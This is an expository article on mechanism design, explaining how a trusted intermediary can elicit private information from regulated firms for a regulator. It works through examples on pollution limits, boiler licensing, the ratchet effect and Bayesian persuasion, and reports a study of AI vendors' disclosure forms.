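# Trusted intermediaries for eliciting private information from regulated firms

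## The regulator, the firm and the intermediary

A trusted intermediary is a neutral party that receives confidential information from a regulated firm and passes a summary of it to the regulator, following a rule that both sides know beforehand. The arrangement addresses the common problem that an agency bases limits, prices and permits on facts that only the firm knows well, and the firm has reason to distort or withhold those facts because it can guess how the agency will use them. Economists usually call the intermediary a mediator. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2026) allows the mediator to be an automated algorithm instead of a person or an office, as long as it provides the same commitment as a human mediator.

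The theory belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested people to reveal what they know. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper for that year's economics prize, traces the field to Leonid Hurwicz. In 1960 he described an institution as a communication system in which participants send messages to one another or to a "message center". A rule then determines the outcome from the messages. Incentives entered the theory only in 1972, when Hurwicz asked whether participants would want to send truthful messages.

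### A plant that knows its own costs

In a simple example, a plant discharges a pollutant into a river. Its managers know what it would cost to cut the discharge, but the regulator does not. The regulator has to choose between a strict limit and a lenient one. It prefers the strict limit for a plant with low costs and the lenient limit for a plant with high costs, and it believes from experience that three plants in ten have high costs. The plant wants the lenient limit in either case.

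The plant's true cost is its *type*, the general term for a firm's private information. The plant gives the intermediary a *report*, and the intermediary passes on a *summary*, which can be as blunt as the words "lenient limit" and can be partly random.

Much depends on what kind of report the plant can make. "Our costs are high" is an *unverifiable claim*, or cheap talk, because any plant can say it at no cost, whether or not it is true. *Hard evidence* is a report that some types cannot send. For example, a land survey showing that the site has no room for the cheap kind of filter rules out the low-cost type, because a low-cost plant could not produce that survey without forging it. *Mediated Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) formalizes this by attaching to each message the set of types that can send it. A message is informative if that set excludes at least one type.

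*Commitment* is the ability to bind oneself in advance to a rule that one would later prefer to break. The intermediary needs it because, once it has heard that a plant's costs are low, it may well be tempted to tell the regulator outright. Commitment does not require the power to check reports. In Corrao and Dai's model, the mediator can bind itself to any rule but cannot check whether the report is true.

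### The order of moves

In the standard model, which Whitmeyer and Zhang set out in this form, events run as follows.

1. The intermediary publishes its rule, which gives the probability of each summary after each possible report.
2. The firm learns its type.
3. The firm reports to the intermediary in confidence.
4. The intermediary draws a summary according to the rule and sends it to the regulator.
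5. The regulator, who sees the summary but not the report, acts.

Because the rule is set first, the firm can work out what each report will lead to, and the regulator can work out what each summary implies about the firm. Two conditions determine whether the scheme works. In these conditions, q(a | θ) is the probability that the regulator takes action a when the firm's type is θ, μ(θ) is the regulator's prior belief in that type, and v and u are the payoffs of the firm and the regulator, respectively.

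*Incentive compatibility* means that no type of firm gains by reporting as another. For unverifiable claims, it requires for every pair of types θ and θ′

Σₐ q(a | θ) v(a, θ) ≥ Σₐ q(a | θ′) v(a, θ).

*Obedience* means that the regulator, knowing only the summary, wants to take the action that the summary recommends. For every recommended action a and every alternative b,

Σ_θ μ(θ) q(a | θ) [u(a, θ) − u(b, θ)] ≥ 0.

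In the plant example, suppose the regulator scores 1 when the limit suits the plant's costs and 0 when it does not. The intermediary recommends the lenient limit after every high-cost report and, with probability x, after a low-cost report. Obedience requires that at least half the plants that get the lenient recommendation have high costs. Since a plant has high costs with probability 0.3, this means 0.3 ≥ 0.7x, or x ≤ 3/7. But a low-cost plant can raise its chance of getting the lenient limit from x to 1 by lying, so it reports truthfully only if x = 1. The regulator would then ignore the recommendation, because x is above 3/7.

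A more sophisticated rule would not fix the scheme. Both types of plant prefer the lenient limit, so they will report honestly only if both reports lead to it equally often. But then the regulator can't learn anything about a plant's type from the recommendation, and falls back on the strict limit for everyone. The intermediary is therefore of no use to either side when there are two possible limits, the plant always prefers the same one, and nobody can check its claims.

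The land survey changes this. Let the intermediary recommend the lenient limit to any plant that submits a survey, and with probability 3/7 to any plant that does not. The low-cost plant cannot improve on 3/7, the high-cost plant is happy to submit, and the regulator is willing to follow. Plants now get the lenient limit 60 per cent of the time, where before they never got it. The regulator, though, is right in 70 per cent of cases, exactly as often as when it imposed the strict limit on everyone and heard nothing. If the intermediary set x at zero, the regulator would be right every time. Obedience is a low bar: it ensures that the regulator has no reason to disregard the summary, and leaves open whether the summary was worth having. (Whitmeyer and Zhang are interested in how far evidence lets the firm get its own way through a mediator. They find that if its payoff does not depend on its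 type, every obedient outcome is within reach exactly when every type has a message that only it can send, a property called complete provability.)

### The revelation principle with a mediator

Real firms pad their estimates, regulators discount the padding, and the two sides haggle. It is still enough to study only arrangements in which the firm is honest and the regulator obedient, because whatever the parties can achieve in equilibrium through any form of communication, they can also achieve by reporting truthfully to a mediator and obeying its recommendations. This result is the revelation principle, which Roger Myerson stated for this setting in 1982. It underlies the idea of a communication equilibrium, due to Myerson and, in *An approach to communication equilibria* (1986), to Forges.

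*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson 2007) gives the proof in words, and it also applies to the plant. Suppose that under some existing arrangement plants overstate their costs by half, and the regulator, knowing this, marks the figures down. A mediator could instead ask for the true cost, compute the inflated figure that a plant with that cost used to send, work out what the regulator would have done in response under the old arrangement, and recommend that action. If the plant could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by sending a different figure under the old arrangement, so the old arrangement would not have been an equilibrium. The same argument applies to a regulator that could gain by disobeying the recommendation.

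In the plant's case, the firm has the information and may be tempted to misreport it, while the regulator makes the decision and may be tempted to disregard the mediator's recommendation. Often one party faces both temptations. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) studies firms that report to a mediator and then set their own prices. Checking honesty and obedience separately is not enough in that setting, because the mediator must also prevent double deviations, in which a firm misreports and then departs from the price recommended to it.

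The principle is a tool for finding the limits of what communication can achieve. It shows that honesty is *an* equilibrium, but the same scheme may have other equilibria with worse outcomes, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that the principle does not rule them out. The academy also stresses that a scheme of direct, truthful reports does not describe any real institution, so the designer has to translate it into something an agency could run.

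Confidentiality also affects whether honesty is the more profitable choice. In Myerson's example, an object is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $20 or $100 to the buyer, with equal odds, and a mediator recommends whether to trade and at what price. If the mediator always splits the difference between the reported values, a seller who values the object at $0 expects a profit of $30 from honesty and $45 from claiming $80. The mediator can restore honesty, but only by refusing some trades that it knows would benefit both sides. Under the symmetric plans that Myerson considers, it must refuse at least one in six trades between a $0 seller and a $20 buyer, or between an $80 seller and a $100 buyer. This works only if the two sides report separately. A $0 seller who learned that the buyer had already reported $100 would lie, because the expected profit would be about $67 from lying and $50 from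 honesty.

So a mediator often has to make less use of what it hears than it could, or it will stop hearing it.

### Two meanings of full disclosure

In the extreme case, the intermediary gives the regulator the same summary whatever the firm reports. The report then has no effect on what happens to the firm, so no type gains by lying, and incentive compatibility holds. The regulator learns nothing and does what it would have done anyway, so obedience holds too. Dai and Merotto make the corresponding point about the competing firms in their model, that the outcome without any communication is always a communication equilibrium.

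It follows that *full disclosure to the intermediary*, in which every type of firm reports truthfully and completely, can always be arranged if the summary reveals little enough. This is the easy part of the incentive problem, but the result is somewhat fragile. A firm whose report changes nothing has no reason to lie, but it also has no reason to put effort into the report, so a form that takes a week to fill in would be enough to discourage full disclosure. The result also assumes that the firm believes the intermediary will keep its report confidential.

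*Full information for the regulator*, in which the regulator learns the firm's type, is much harder to get. In the polluting plant example, the silent summary secures full disclosure to the intermediary with or without a land survey, but the regulator can learn the plant's costs only if the survey exists. An intermediary that reports excellent cooperation from industry may be right and still have nothing useful to tell the regulator. Anyone designing or judging such an arrangement needs to know how much the summary can reveal before some type of firm would rather lie.

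### What a regulator pays for the truth

A regulator that can pay subsidies can do better. The classic analysis of how much better, Baron and Myerson's *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982), has no intermediary. It considers a monopolist that knows its costs and a regulator that does not. The regulator announces a price and a subsidy for every cost that the firm might report. It chooses them to maximise expected welfare while ensuring that the firm does not make a loss and has no incentive to misstate its costs.

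The regulator has full commitment here, meaning that it has published its rule and cannot go back on it after hearing the report. It therefore needs no third party and is in effect its own intermediary. The obedience condition does not apply, because the regulator makes no new choice once it is informed. The rule must still be incentive compatible, and making it so costs money.

To show why, Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, reduce the model to two possible costs per unit, a low one and a high one, with a gap of Δc between them. Suppose a low-cost firm claims to be a high-cost firm. It gets the high-cost firm's price and subsidy, and it saves Δc on every unit it sells. To keep it honest, the regulator must leave it at least that much:

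R_L ≥ R_H + Δc · Q(p_H),

where R_L and R_H are the profits of the two types, including the subsidy, and Q(p_H) is the quantity that customers buy at the high-cost firm's price. Even if the regulator holds the high-cost firm to zero profit, the low-cost firm keeps something. This is its *information rent*, the profit that it earns only because the regulator does not know its type.

The regulator can reduce the low-cost firm's rent by setting the high-cost firm's price above cost. The high-cost firm then sells fewer units, so a low-cost firm posing as a high-cost one earns the difference between the two costs on fewer units and has less reason to lie. The low-cost firm's own price stays at cost. The drawback is that when costs really are high, customers pay too much and buy too little.

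With a continuous range of costs, the same trade-off leads to a single formula. Let F(c) be the probability that the firm's cost is c or less, and f(c) the density at c. A regulator that gives no weight to the firm's profit should treat a firm with cost c as if its cost were

c + F(c)/f(c),

which economists call the *virtual cost*. Wei and Zou (2025), in *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy*, explain the second term. If the regulator asks for one more unit from a firm with cost c, it has to leave an extra dollar with every type whose cost is lower, since each of them could have claimed to be that firm. The chance of meeting one of those cheaper types is F(c), and f(c) measures how likely the type that supplies the extra unit is. If the regulator gives profit a weight α between 0 and 1, the second term shrinks to (1 − α)F(c)/f(c). The same correction is still in use: Mäkimattila (2026),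 in *Inequality-Aware Regulation*, applies it to a firm that sells a range of qualities to richer and poorer customers.

In the river example, suppose each plant can keep one tonne of pollutant out of the water, at a cost uniformly distributed between $20 and $60. Then F(c)/f(c) is c − 20, and the virtual cost is 2c − 20. A plant with a cost of $40 therefore counts as if its cost were $60.

Suppose cleaning up a tonne is worth $80 to the public. A regulator that knew every plant's cost would pay each one exactly that cost and gain $40 per plant on average. A regulator that does not know the costs should buy only from plants for which 2c − 20 is at most 80, meaning those with costs up to $50. It can do this by offering every plant $50. A plant with a cost of $30 then keeps $20 as profit. The quarter of plants with costs above $50 do nothing, although each could clean up its tonne for less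 than $80. The regulator's average gain falls to $22.50 per plant, with $11.25 of the shortfall going to plants as rents and $6.25 lost on tonnes that stay in the river. The regulator learns only which side of $50 each plant's cost falls on. It could also ask for exact costs and expect honest answers, but only because the answers would not affect the payment.

Armstrong and Sappington note that if the regulator values a dollar of profit as much as a dollar of consumer surplus (α = 1), it can pay the firm the whole consumer surplus, and the firm will then choose the efficient price. The regulator can also achieve its full-information outcome, without paying any rent, when the firm's private information is about demand and the firm's marginal cost is known and does not fall with output.

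A more serious limitation is that Baron and Myerson's regulator can pay subsidies and keep promises, and many regulators can do neither. Wei and Zou cite the French ferry operator Société Nationale Corse-Méditerranée, which had to repay €220 million of state aid that European Union rules did not permit. They find that, under fairly simple conditions, a regulator that can tax but not subsidise should leave prices untaxed up to a benchmark and tax higher prices at a rising rate. Firms with intermediate costs then all charge the benchmark price. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, rule out taxes too and give conditions under which the best policy is a price cap. A cap requires no report from the firm. In these models, a regulator that cannot pay firms for honest reports does best with a rule that needs far less information.

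The other weakness is that a regulator may be unable to make credible promises about how it will use what it learns. If it learns this year that a plant's costs are low, it can tighten the plant's limit next year (the ratchet effect). A plant that expects this will want more than this year's information rent before it tells the truth. An intermediary can help by withholding the facts that the regulator could not credibly promise to leave unused.

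## Find out why the firm withholds information

An intermediary changes who sees the firm's information, so it can help when the firm withholds information for fear that others will learn it. It helps much less when the firm has no evidence, finds the evidence too expensive to produce, or expects the regulator to use the facts to cut its price. The first task is to find out which of these reasons applies, because sometimes the regulator doesn't need an intermediary.

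### When silence gives the firm away

Suppose a plant wants a licence for a new boiler. The boiler can run safely for 100, 40 or 10 hours a week, and the regulator thinks the three figures equally likely. The plant has a test certificate stating the true figure. It can show or withhold the certificate, but it cannot forge one. The regulator licenses the number of hours it expects to be safe, and the plant wants as many hours as possible.

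1. If every plant kept quiet, the regulator would license the average, 50 hours. A plant with a 100-hour boiler does better by showing its certificate.
2. Once the 100-hour plants show theirs, a silent plant must have a 40-hour or a 10-hour boiler, and the regulator licenses it for 25 hours. A plant with a 40-hour boiler now does better by showing its certificate too.
3. Only the 10-hour plants remain. The regulator licenses a silent plant for 10 hours, which is what the plant would get by showing its certificate.

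This is called *unravelling*. The regulator learns every plant's type from the plant itself and pays nothing for it. An intermediary could not improve on this, and would leave the regulator knowing less if it made the certificates less precise.

Vague statements do not help the weaker plants. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxed apples who may understate the number of apples but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for what he calls persuasion games, and one of his examples is a regulated firm facing its regulator. The decision-maker adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes the worst about anything the firm leaves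 out, so the firm does best by disclosing everything.

The argument holds only if someone punishes false certificates, showing a certificate costs the firm nothing, and the regulator knows in which direction the firm would like to sway its decision. The regulator must also know that the certificate exists, which Milgrom admits is a strong assumption. In effect, his buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Finally, the regulator has to act on its suspicions. Milgrom's game has another equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores every report and the seller therefore reports nothing useful. He dismisses it as unreasonable because a buyer would hardly ignore precise information. But an agency whose procedures require it to treat an unanswered question as neutral is in a similar position to that buyer, and the process stops before the second step.

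A firm may also withhold information because the regulator can't read or understand all of it. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who could explain a contribution to the study of ulcers only by giving the patient something like four years of medical school. Milgrom considers a seller who has N pieces of data and a buyer who can take in only k of them. In equilibrium, the seller reports the k most favourable. The buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported, but does not learn what they are. An intermediary with more staff and expertise than the regulator could read the whole file, so it helps even when the firm isn't hiding anything from rivals or the public.

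### When disclosure costs the firm something

Now suppose that the boiler certificate also describes the design of the burner, and that the regulator has to publish whatever it receives. Rivals copy the design, and the plant loses business worth as much to it as 40 licensed hours. A plant with a 100-hour boiler still shows its certificate, because it keeps the equivalent of 60 hours, more than the 50 it would get if every plant stayed silent. A plant with a 40-hour boiler would be left with nothing if it showed its certificate, so it withholds it. The regulator cannot tell this plant from one with a 10-hour boiler and licenses both for 25 hours. The 40-hour boiler then stands idle for 15 hours a week when it could safely run, and the 10-hour boiler runs 15 hours a week longer than it should.

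Robert Verrecchia analysed this case in 1983, modelling a manager who decides whether to tell the market what an asset is worth. The manager discloses the news if it is good enough and otherwise withholds it. According to Richarson's summary in *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001), the threshold for disclosure rises with the fixed cost of disclosing. Verrecchia later found that the threshold falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information harms the firm more. Zhu adds, in lecture slides on the 1983 model, that the cost may fall over time, which would lower the threshold. A regulator that can wait may therefore get information that the firm withholds today without offering anything in return.

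An intermediary suits this case well because it can read the certificate and pass on the number of hours without revealing the burner design. This removes the loss of 40, so the 40-hour plant comes forward and unravelling is complete. The 10-hour plant would prefer otherwise but cannot prevent it. The arrangement works only if rivals cannot infer the design from the number of hours or get access to the intermediary's files.

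A trusted intermediary would not work if the cost of 40 were the price of testing the boiler. A plant pays for a test whoever reads the result, so the regulator would have to subsidise the test or accept a cheaper one. Either the price of testing or the cost of revealing the result can lead the weaker plants to submit nothing, so a designer who sees only that they submit nothing can't tell which is the reason.

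### When nobody knows whether the firm has evidence

Accounting researchers call information *proprietary* if disclosing it could change the firm's future earnings, as disclosing the burner design would. The definition comes from *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985), which is about the harder question of why managers also withhold information that is not proprietary. The explanation usually associated with Dye is that outsiders do not know whether managers have any information to disclose.

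In the boiler example, suppose that one plant in four has never tested its boiler and that the rest are divided equally among the three types. The 100-hour and 40-hour plants show their certificates as before. The silent plants now include both the 10-hour plants and the untested plants, whose boilers can run for 50 hours on average. The regulator can't tell the two groups apart, so it licenses every silent plant for 30 hours. Each 10-hour plant therefore gets three times what is safe, and each untested plant gets 20 hours less than it would if the regulator knew it was untested.

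A promise of confidentiality does nothing here. The 10-hour plant has no fear of rivals, and it can tell an intermediary that it has no certificate as easily as it can tell the regulator. An intermediary helps only if it can find out whether a test took place, for example by searching the plant's records or asking the laboratory. The regulator could also get the same result without one, by requiring every plant to test or every laboratory to register its tests. (A testing requirement also deals with plants that avoid testing so as to have nothing to report.)

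Outside information helps too. In Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, the threshold for disclosure falls steadily as investors become more likely to be informed already. Firms might therefore disclose more to a regulator that has a few inspectors of its own, even if those inspectors never visit them. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, offers a theory of selective disclosure for managers whose information is partly proprietary. But when a firm hands over only half a file, it may have withheld the rest because it is proprietary or for another reason.

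### When the regulator will use the answer against the firm

In all these cases, at least one firm wants the regulator to know the truth about it. A firm with low costs doesn't want this when the regulator also sets the price.

Suppose a project is worth 10 to the regulator. It costs the firm 2 with probability 0.4 and 6 with probability 0.6, and the firm cannot prove which. The regulator makes one offer, which the firm accepts if it covers the cost. The firm always accepts an offer of 6, which leaves the regulator a gain of 4. An offer of 2 would leave the regulator a gain of 8, but only a low-cost firm would accept it, so the expected gain is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. A regulator that doesn't know the cost therefore offers 6, and a low-cost firm makes a profit of 4. If the regulator learns that the cost is 2, it offers 2, and the firm makes no profit.

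Knowing the cost would raise the regulator's expected gain from 4 to 5.6. The firm would expect to lose the same 1.6 (0.4 × 4), because the project goes ahead in either case and the information only moves money from the firm to the regulator. The regulator could not gain by buying the information either, since a low-cost firm would want at least 4 for it and the regulator would save only 4.

An intermediary does not change this, for the same reason that it could not help with the plant that always wanted the lenient limit. A low-cost firm will report honestly only if honesty does not make the low offer more likely. But then no more than 40 per cent of the firms that get the low offer have low costs, and the regulator is willing to make that offer only if at least half do. The intermediary may learn every firm's cost, but only if its summary does not change the price, so confidentiality alone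 cannot get firms to reveal information whose only use is to lower the price.

*Voluntary disclosure in bilateral transactions* (Glode, Opp and Zhang, 2018) studies an informed buyer who can make verifiable statements to a seller with the power to set the price. Full disclosure would cost the buyer all its profit, so unravelling fails. Total silence is not best for the buyer either, because an uninformed seller may ask too much and lose the sale.

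In one case of Glode and colleagues' example, the asset is worth 1 to the seller and anything from 1 to 2 to the buyer, with all values equally likely. A seller who knows nothing more asks 1.50, and half the sales fail. Now suppose the buyer can prove only whether its value is above or below 1.50. If it is above, the seller still asks 1.50 and the buyer always accepts. If it is below, the seller drops the price to 1.25, and half of the sales that would have failed go through. Some buyers are better off and none are worse off. Glode and colleagues prove that the informed side always does best by disclosing only part of its information, and that every worthwhile trade then goes through. Both sides can therefore gain from sharing this kind of information, even as a coarse summary. The project above offers no such gain, because the uninformed regulator already pays enough for every firm to accept.

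### The ratchet effect

A regulator often learns a firm's cost without asking, by watching how the firm performs. The firm can then avoid stricter terms next year only by performing worse this year. This is the ratchet effect, an idea that came from the study of planned economies. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, start from the well-known observation that firms underproduce when the planner revises their targets based on past output. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, find the same pattern in market economies. Electric utilities that cut their costs lose the benefit at the next price review, and garment workers at Levi's reportedly hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive.

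Suppose the project above comes up again next year, and the firm cares as much about next year's profit as about this year's. The regulator tries to get low-cost firms to reveal their cost by offering a higher price this year, P, to any firm that declares a cost of 2. A low-cost firm that doesn't declare earns 4 this year and 4 next year. If it declares, it earns P − 2 this year and nothing next year, when the regulator offers only 2. P must therefore be at least 10, the full value of the project. At that price a high-cost firm also declares a cost of 2, earns 4 this year, and rejects next year's offer. The regulator then learns nothing from the declaration, and raising P only makes lying more attractive.

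Laffont and Tirole prove a general version for firms whose efficiency varies continuously and whose costs the regulator observes. No first-year contract, however generous, leads every type of firm to choose a different cost level and so reveal its efficiency. If one did, each firm would be choosing the best cost level for itself this year, so producing at a very slightly higher cost would lose it almost nothing. But the regulator would take it for a slightly less efficient firm and pay it more next year, and that gain would exceed the loss. Every firm would therefore raise its costs a little, and its choice would no longer reveal its true type. When the regulator is only slightly unsure of the firm's efficiency, setting nearly all types the same cost target in the first year is close to the best it can do.

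The result is less bleak with only a few types of firm. Freixas and colleagues' model has two, and a productive firm can hide only by producing less and giving up part of this year's bonus. The firm reveals itself if that sacrifice is larger than anything it could gain next year, hides if the sacrifice is small enough, and hides some of the time in between. In the ordinary case a higher bonus makes hiding more expensive, so the planner should set the first-year bonus at least as high as it would for a single year. A long relationship does not necessarily solve the problem. *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, by Gerardi and Maestri, models an employer and a worker who deal with each other indefinitely under short-term contracts. When both are very patient and the worker is unlikely to be productive, the employer offers the same contract to both types of worker.

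The regulator could remove the ratchet by making binding promises. Laffont and Tirole show that it would then offer the same contract in both years and not use what it learned in the first. They doubt it can make such promises, mainly because the current administration cannot bind the next one. They add that contracts are costly to write, and that nobody can describe a technology that does not yet exist.

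An intermediary can replace the missing promise if it runs the first-year contract and keeps the results, including the payments, from whoever sets the next price. The regulator then starts the second year knowing no more than it did at the start of the first. This preserves whatever the first-year contract achieved, but it does not get the regulator a lower price. The arrangement is most useful when the firm's file also contains facts unrelated to the price. For example, a file that reveals a plant's costs may also show which valves would fail in a flood. The intermediary can pass on the list of valves and withhold the costs, provided nobody can infer the costs from the list.

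### What vendors told interviewers

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on which reasons matter in practice. The researchers studied the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions that a coalition of American state and local governments asks sellers of AI systems to complete. The coalition publishes the answers in a searchable register. The researchers scored 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies.

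Vendors consistently said that the risk of exposure made them cautious. One assumed that rivals could use the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal law on access to public records, or its state equivalents to obtain anything a company wrote to an agency: "everything's FOIAed... what you're putting in could get right into your competitor's hands." Another would leave the company's methods off the form because "that's our edge." Small firms without legal departments worried most.

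The forms fit this account. Sixteen of the 39 got full marks for explaining the system's purpose, which vendors are happy to make public. Twenty-two got the lowest mark on training data, and 21 reported no performance results. Some vendors left fields blank or supplied broken links.

But a vendor with poor results, or with none, would have left the same gaps and would be unlikely to admit that to an interviewer. Kuehnert and colleagues also found two reasons unrelated to secrecy. Many vendors build on another company's model and do not know what data went into it, so an intermediary could not get that information from them. Others treated the form as an advertisement and reported how much time their product saved when asked about its performance.

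The gaps did not set off unravelling either. More than half the vendors say next to nothing about their training data, so a blank answer does not make a vendor stand out, and the coalition's review mainly checks whether the form is complete. Agencies often lacked the expertise to press further. However, one agency's privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it "felt safe in the relationship" and did not expect a trap. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that a firm's candour depends on what it expects the agency to do with an answer, as well as on who else will read it.

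### Telling the reasons apart

Asking the firm why it withholds information is not enough, because a firm that fears a lower price has an incentive to cite trade secrets, which sound more respectable. It is better to change one condition at a time and see what the firm does. If it opens its files in a reading room from which nothing can be removed, it was probably worried about rivals or the public. If it will talk to the agency's safety engineers but not to the office that sets prices, it is worried about the price. If it refuses both, the designer should ask whether the evidence exists and whether the firm's insurers or lenders have already seen it.

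| Reason for silence | Does an intermediary help? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator does not treat gaps as bad news | Not needed | A rule that counts missing answers against the firm, and penalties for false ones |
| The regulator cannot digest the evidence | Yes, if it has the expertise | Access to the whole file |
| Rivals or the public would see it | Yes | Legal protection for the intermediary's files, and a summary that does not give the secret away |
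| The evidence is expensive to produce | No | A subsidy or a cheaper test |
| Nobody can tell whether the firm has evidence | Only if it can search or inspect | Compulsory tests, a register of tests, or independent sources |
| The firm does not have the information | No | A direct approach to the supplier that does |
| The regulator would use it to lower the price | Not for the price itself, but possibly for other facts in the file | A binding promise about future prices, or proof of cost from high-cost firms |

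## When the firm can prove what it reports

Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that a firm can gain from an intermediary even if it has hard evidence it could show the regulator directly and no secrets to keep from rivals. The following example shows that this gain may come entirely at the regulator's expense.

### The approval example

A firm applies to open a chemical plant. The plant is safe with probability 0.4 and dangerous with probability 0.6, and only the firm knows which. The regulator gains 1 from approving a safe plant, loses 1 from approving a dangerous one, and gets 0 from refusing. The firm gets 1 from approval and 0 from refusal, whether or not the plant is safe. A regulator with no further information refuses, because approval would be worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average.

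If nobody can check what the firm says, the problem is the same as in the river plant example. Honesty requires both types to have the same chance of approval, p. Obedience requires 0.4p ≥ 0.6p, so p must be 0. The regulator therefore approves no one, with or without an intermediary.

Now suppose that each type holds a document that the other cannot produce. A safe firm has an inspection report showing that it passed, and a dangerous firm has one showing that it failed. Either can also stay silent. If the firm deals directly with the regulator, a safe firm can always win approval by showing its report, so it will never send a message that makes approval less than certain. If a dangerous firm could send the same message, it would always do so, and the regulator, facing more dangerous firms than safe ones, would refuse everyone who sent it. So safe firms must show their reports, and the regulator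 refuses everyone else. It approves 40 per cent of applicants and gets 0.4, as much as it would get if it could see every plant's condition.

An intermediary can do much better for the firm with the following rule.

- After proof of safety, it recommends approval.
- After proof of danger, it recommends approval with probability 2/3 and refusal with probability 1/3.
- After silence, it recommends refusal.

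A safe firm is certain to be approved if it reports truthfully, so it cannot do better. A dangerous firm cannot produce the document a safe firm would show, so it can only hand over its failed inspection or stay silent. It is approved two times in three if it hands over the inspection and never if it stays silent. Both types are therefore willing to tell the intermediary everything.

The regulator is told to approve all the safe firms (0.4 of applicants) and two-thirds of the dangerous ones (0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4). Half of the plants it is told to approve are therefore dangerous, so approving them has an expected payoff of 0, the same as refusing, and the regulator is willing to approve. It is told to refuse only dangerous plants, and approving any of those would give it a payoff of −1. Both obedience conditions therefore hold, but the first only just holds. If dangerous firms passed any more often,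 the regulator would stop following recommendations to approve.

The approval rate has doubled to 80 per cent, and the regulator's payoff has fallen from 0.4 to 0.

### The benchmark: Bayesian persuasion

No rule that the regulator is willing to follow could give the firm more than 80 per cent. Economists call this limit the *Bayesian persuasion* payoff, after *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), in which a prosecutor tries to persuade a judge to convict. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, the prosecutor wants a conviction either way, and both believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor chooses an investigation in advance and has to report whatever it finds. Under the best investigation for the prosecutor, the judge convicts every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, the same fraction as in the river example,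 where the probabilities were also 0.3 and 0.7.

In general, the persuasion payoff is the most that the firm can expect, before it learns its type, from any obedient outcome:

max over obedient q of Σ_θ μ(θ) Σₐ q(a | θ) v(a, θ).

The persuasion benchmark has no incentive compatibility condition, because its rule responds to the firm's true type and the firm has no opportunity to lie. An intermediary has only what the firm chooses to submit, so it can at best match the benchmark. It can always match direct disclosure by passing on every message unchanged. In the approval example, the firm gets 0.4 from direct disclosure and 0.8 from the intermediary, which equals the persuasion payoff. When claims are unverifiable, the intermediary falls short of that payoff. Corrao and Dai show that this is typical, because a mediator that cannot verify reports reaches the persuasion payoff only when cheap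 talk without a mediator already does.

### Complete provability

An intermediary can match the benchmark whatever the regulator's preferences only if provability is complete, meaning that every type has an *exclusive* message that no other type can send. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, every type can also send a common message, "disclose nothing".

Their main theorem concerns firms whose payoff does not depend on their type, such as an applicant that wants approval whether or not its plant is safe. For these firms, an intermediary can achieve every obedient outcome, whatever the regulator's preferences, if and only if provability is complete. Complete provability is also equivalent to each of two statements about the firm's payoff.

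- Whatever the regulator's preferences, an intermediary can give the firm its persuasion payoff.
- Whenever persuasion would give the firm more than direct disclosure, an intermediary can also give it more.

To see why complete provability is enough, take any obedient outcome q. Each type submits its exclusive message, and the intermediary draws a recommendation with the probabilities that q prescribes for that type. After any other message, the intermediary recommends the firm's least preferred action among those that q ever uses. No type can send another type's exclusive message, and any other deviation leads to this least preferred action, so no type gains by deviating. The regulator follows the recommendations because q is obedient.

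The penalty has to be an action that q already uses, so that the regulator sees that recommendation in the ordinary course of events and has good reason to follow it. In the approval example, a firm that stayed silent would be refused, as would a dangerous firm that confessed and was unlucky, and the regulator could not tell the two apart.

The converse is easier to see with a different decision. Suppose the regulator can award a grant for replacing faulty equipment. Both types of firm want the grant. The regulator gains 1/2 from giving it to a dangerous plant and loses 1 from giving it to a safe one. Safe plants can still prove that they passed inspection, but dangerous plants now have no document at all. Anything a dangerous firm can send, a safe firm can send too, simply by leaving its certificate in the drawer. Safe firms must therefore get the grant at least as often as dangerous ones.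 Let p be the dangerous firms' chance of a grant. The regulator's expected payoff from following recommendations to award it is then at most

0.6 × ½ × p − 0.4 × 1 × p = −0.1p,

so p must be zero and no plant gets a grant. Under persuasion, every dangerous plant could have one.

Whitmeyer and Zhang's proof works the same way for any number of types. If some type has no exclusive message, they choose a regulator that gains slightly from taking the firm's favourite action when the firm is that type and loses when it is any other. The regulator benefits from following the intermediary's recommendation only if that type gets the favourite action more often than every other type. That cannot happen, because some other type can always copy its message. The intermediary therefore achieves nothing, although persuasion would achieve something.

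### How much proof a particular scheme needs

The theorem requires a lot because it covers every regulator that a firm might face. A designer dealing with only one regulator usually needs less. In the approval example, the dangerous firm's failed inspection report is unnecessary, because the intermediary could get the same result by approving every firm that proves it is safe and two-thirds of those that say nothing.

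Another theorem in the same paper shows when this is possible. Call a set of types *provable* if every type in it has a message that nobody outside the set can send. An obedient outcome is attainable exactly when, for every level of payoff, the types that get at least that much form a provable set. (This requires that the types within each provable set have enough different messages for all of them.) Firms that the rule treats better must therefore be able to prove that they are not among those it treats worse. The approval rule meets this condition because it treats safe firms better and they can prove that they are safe, but the grant rule does not, because it would treat dangerous firms better and they cannot prove anything.

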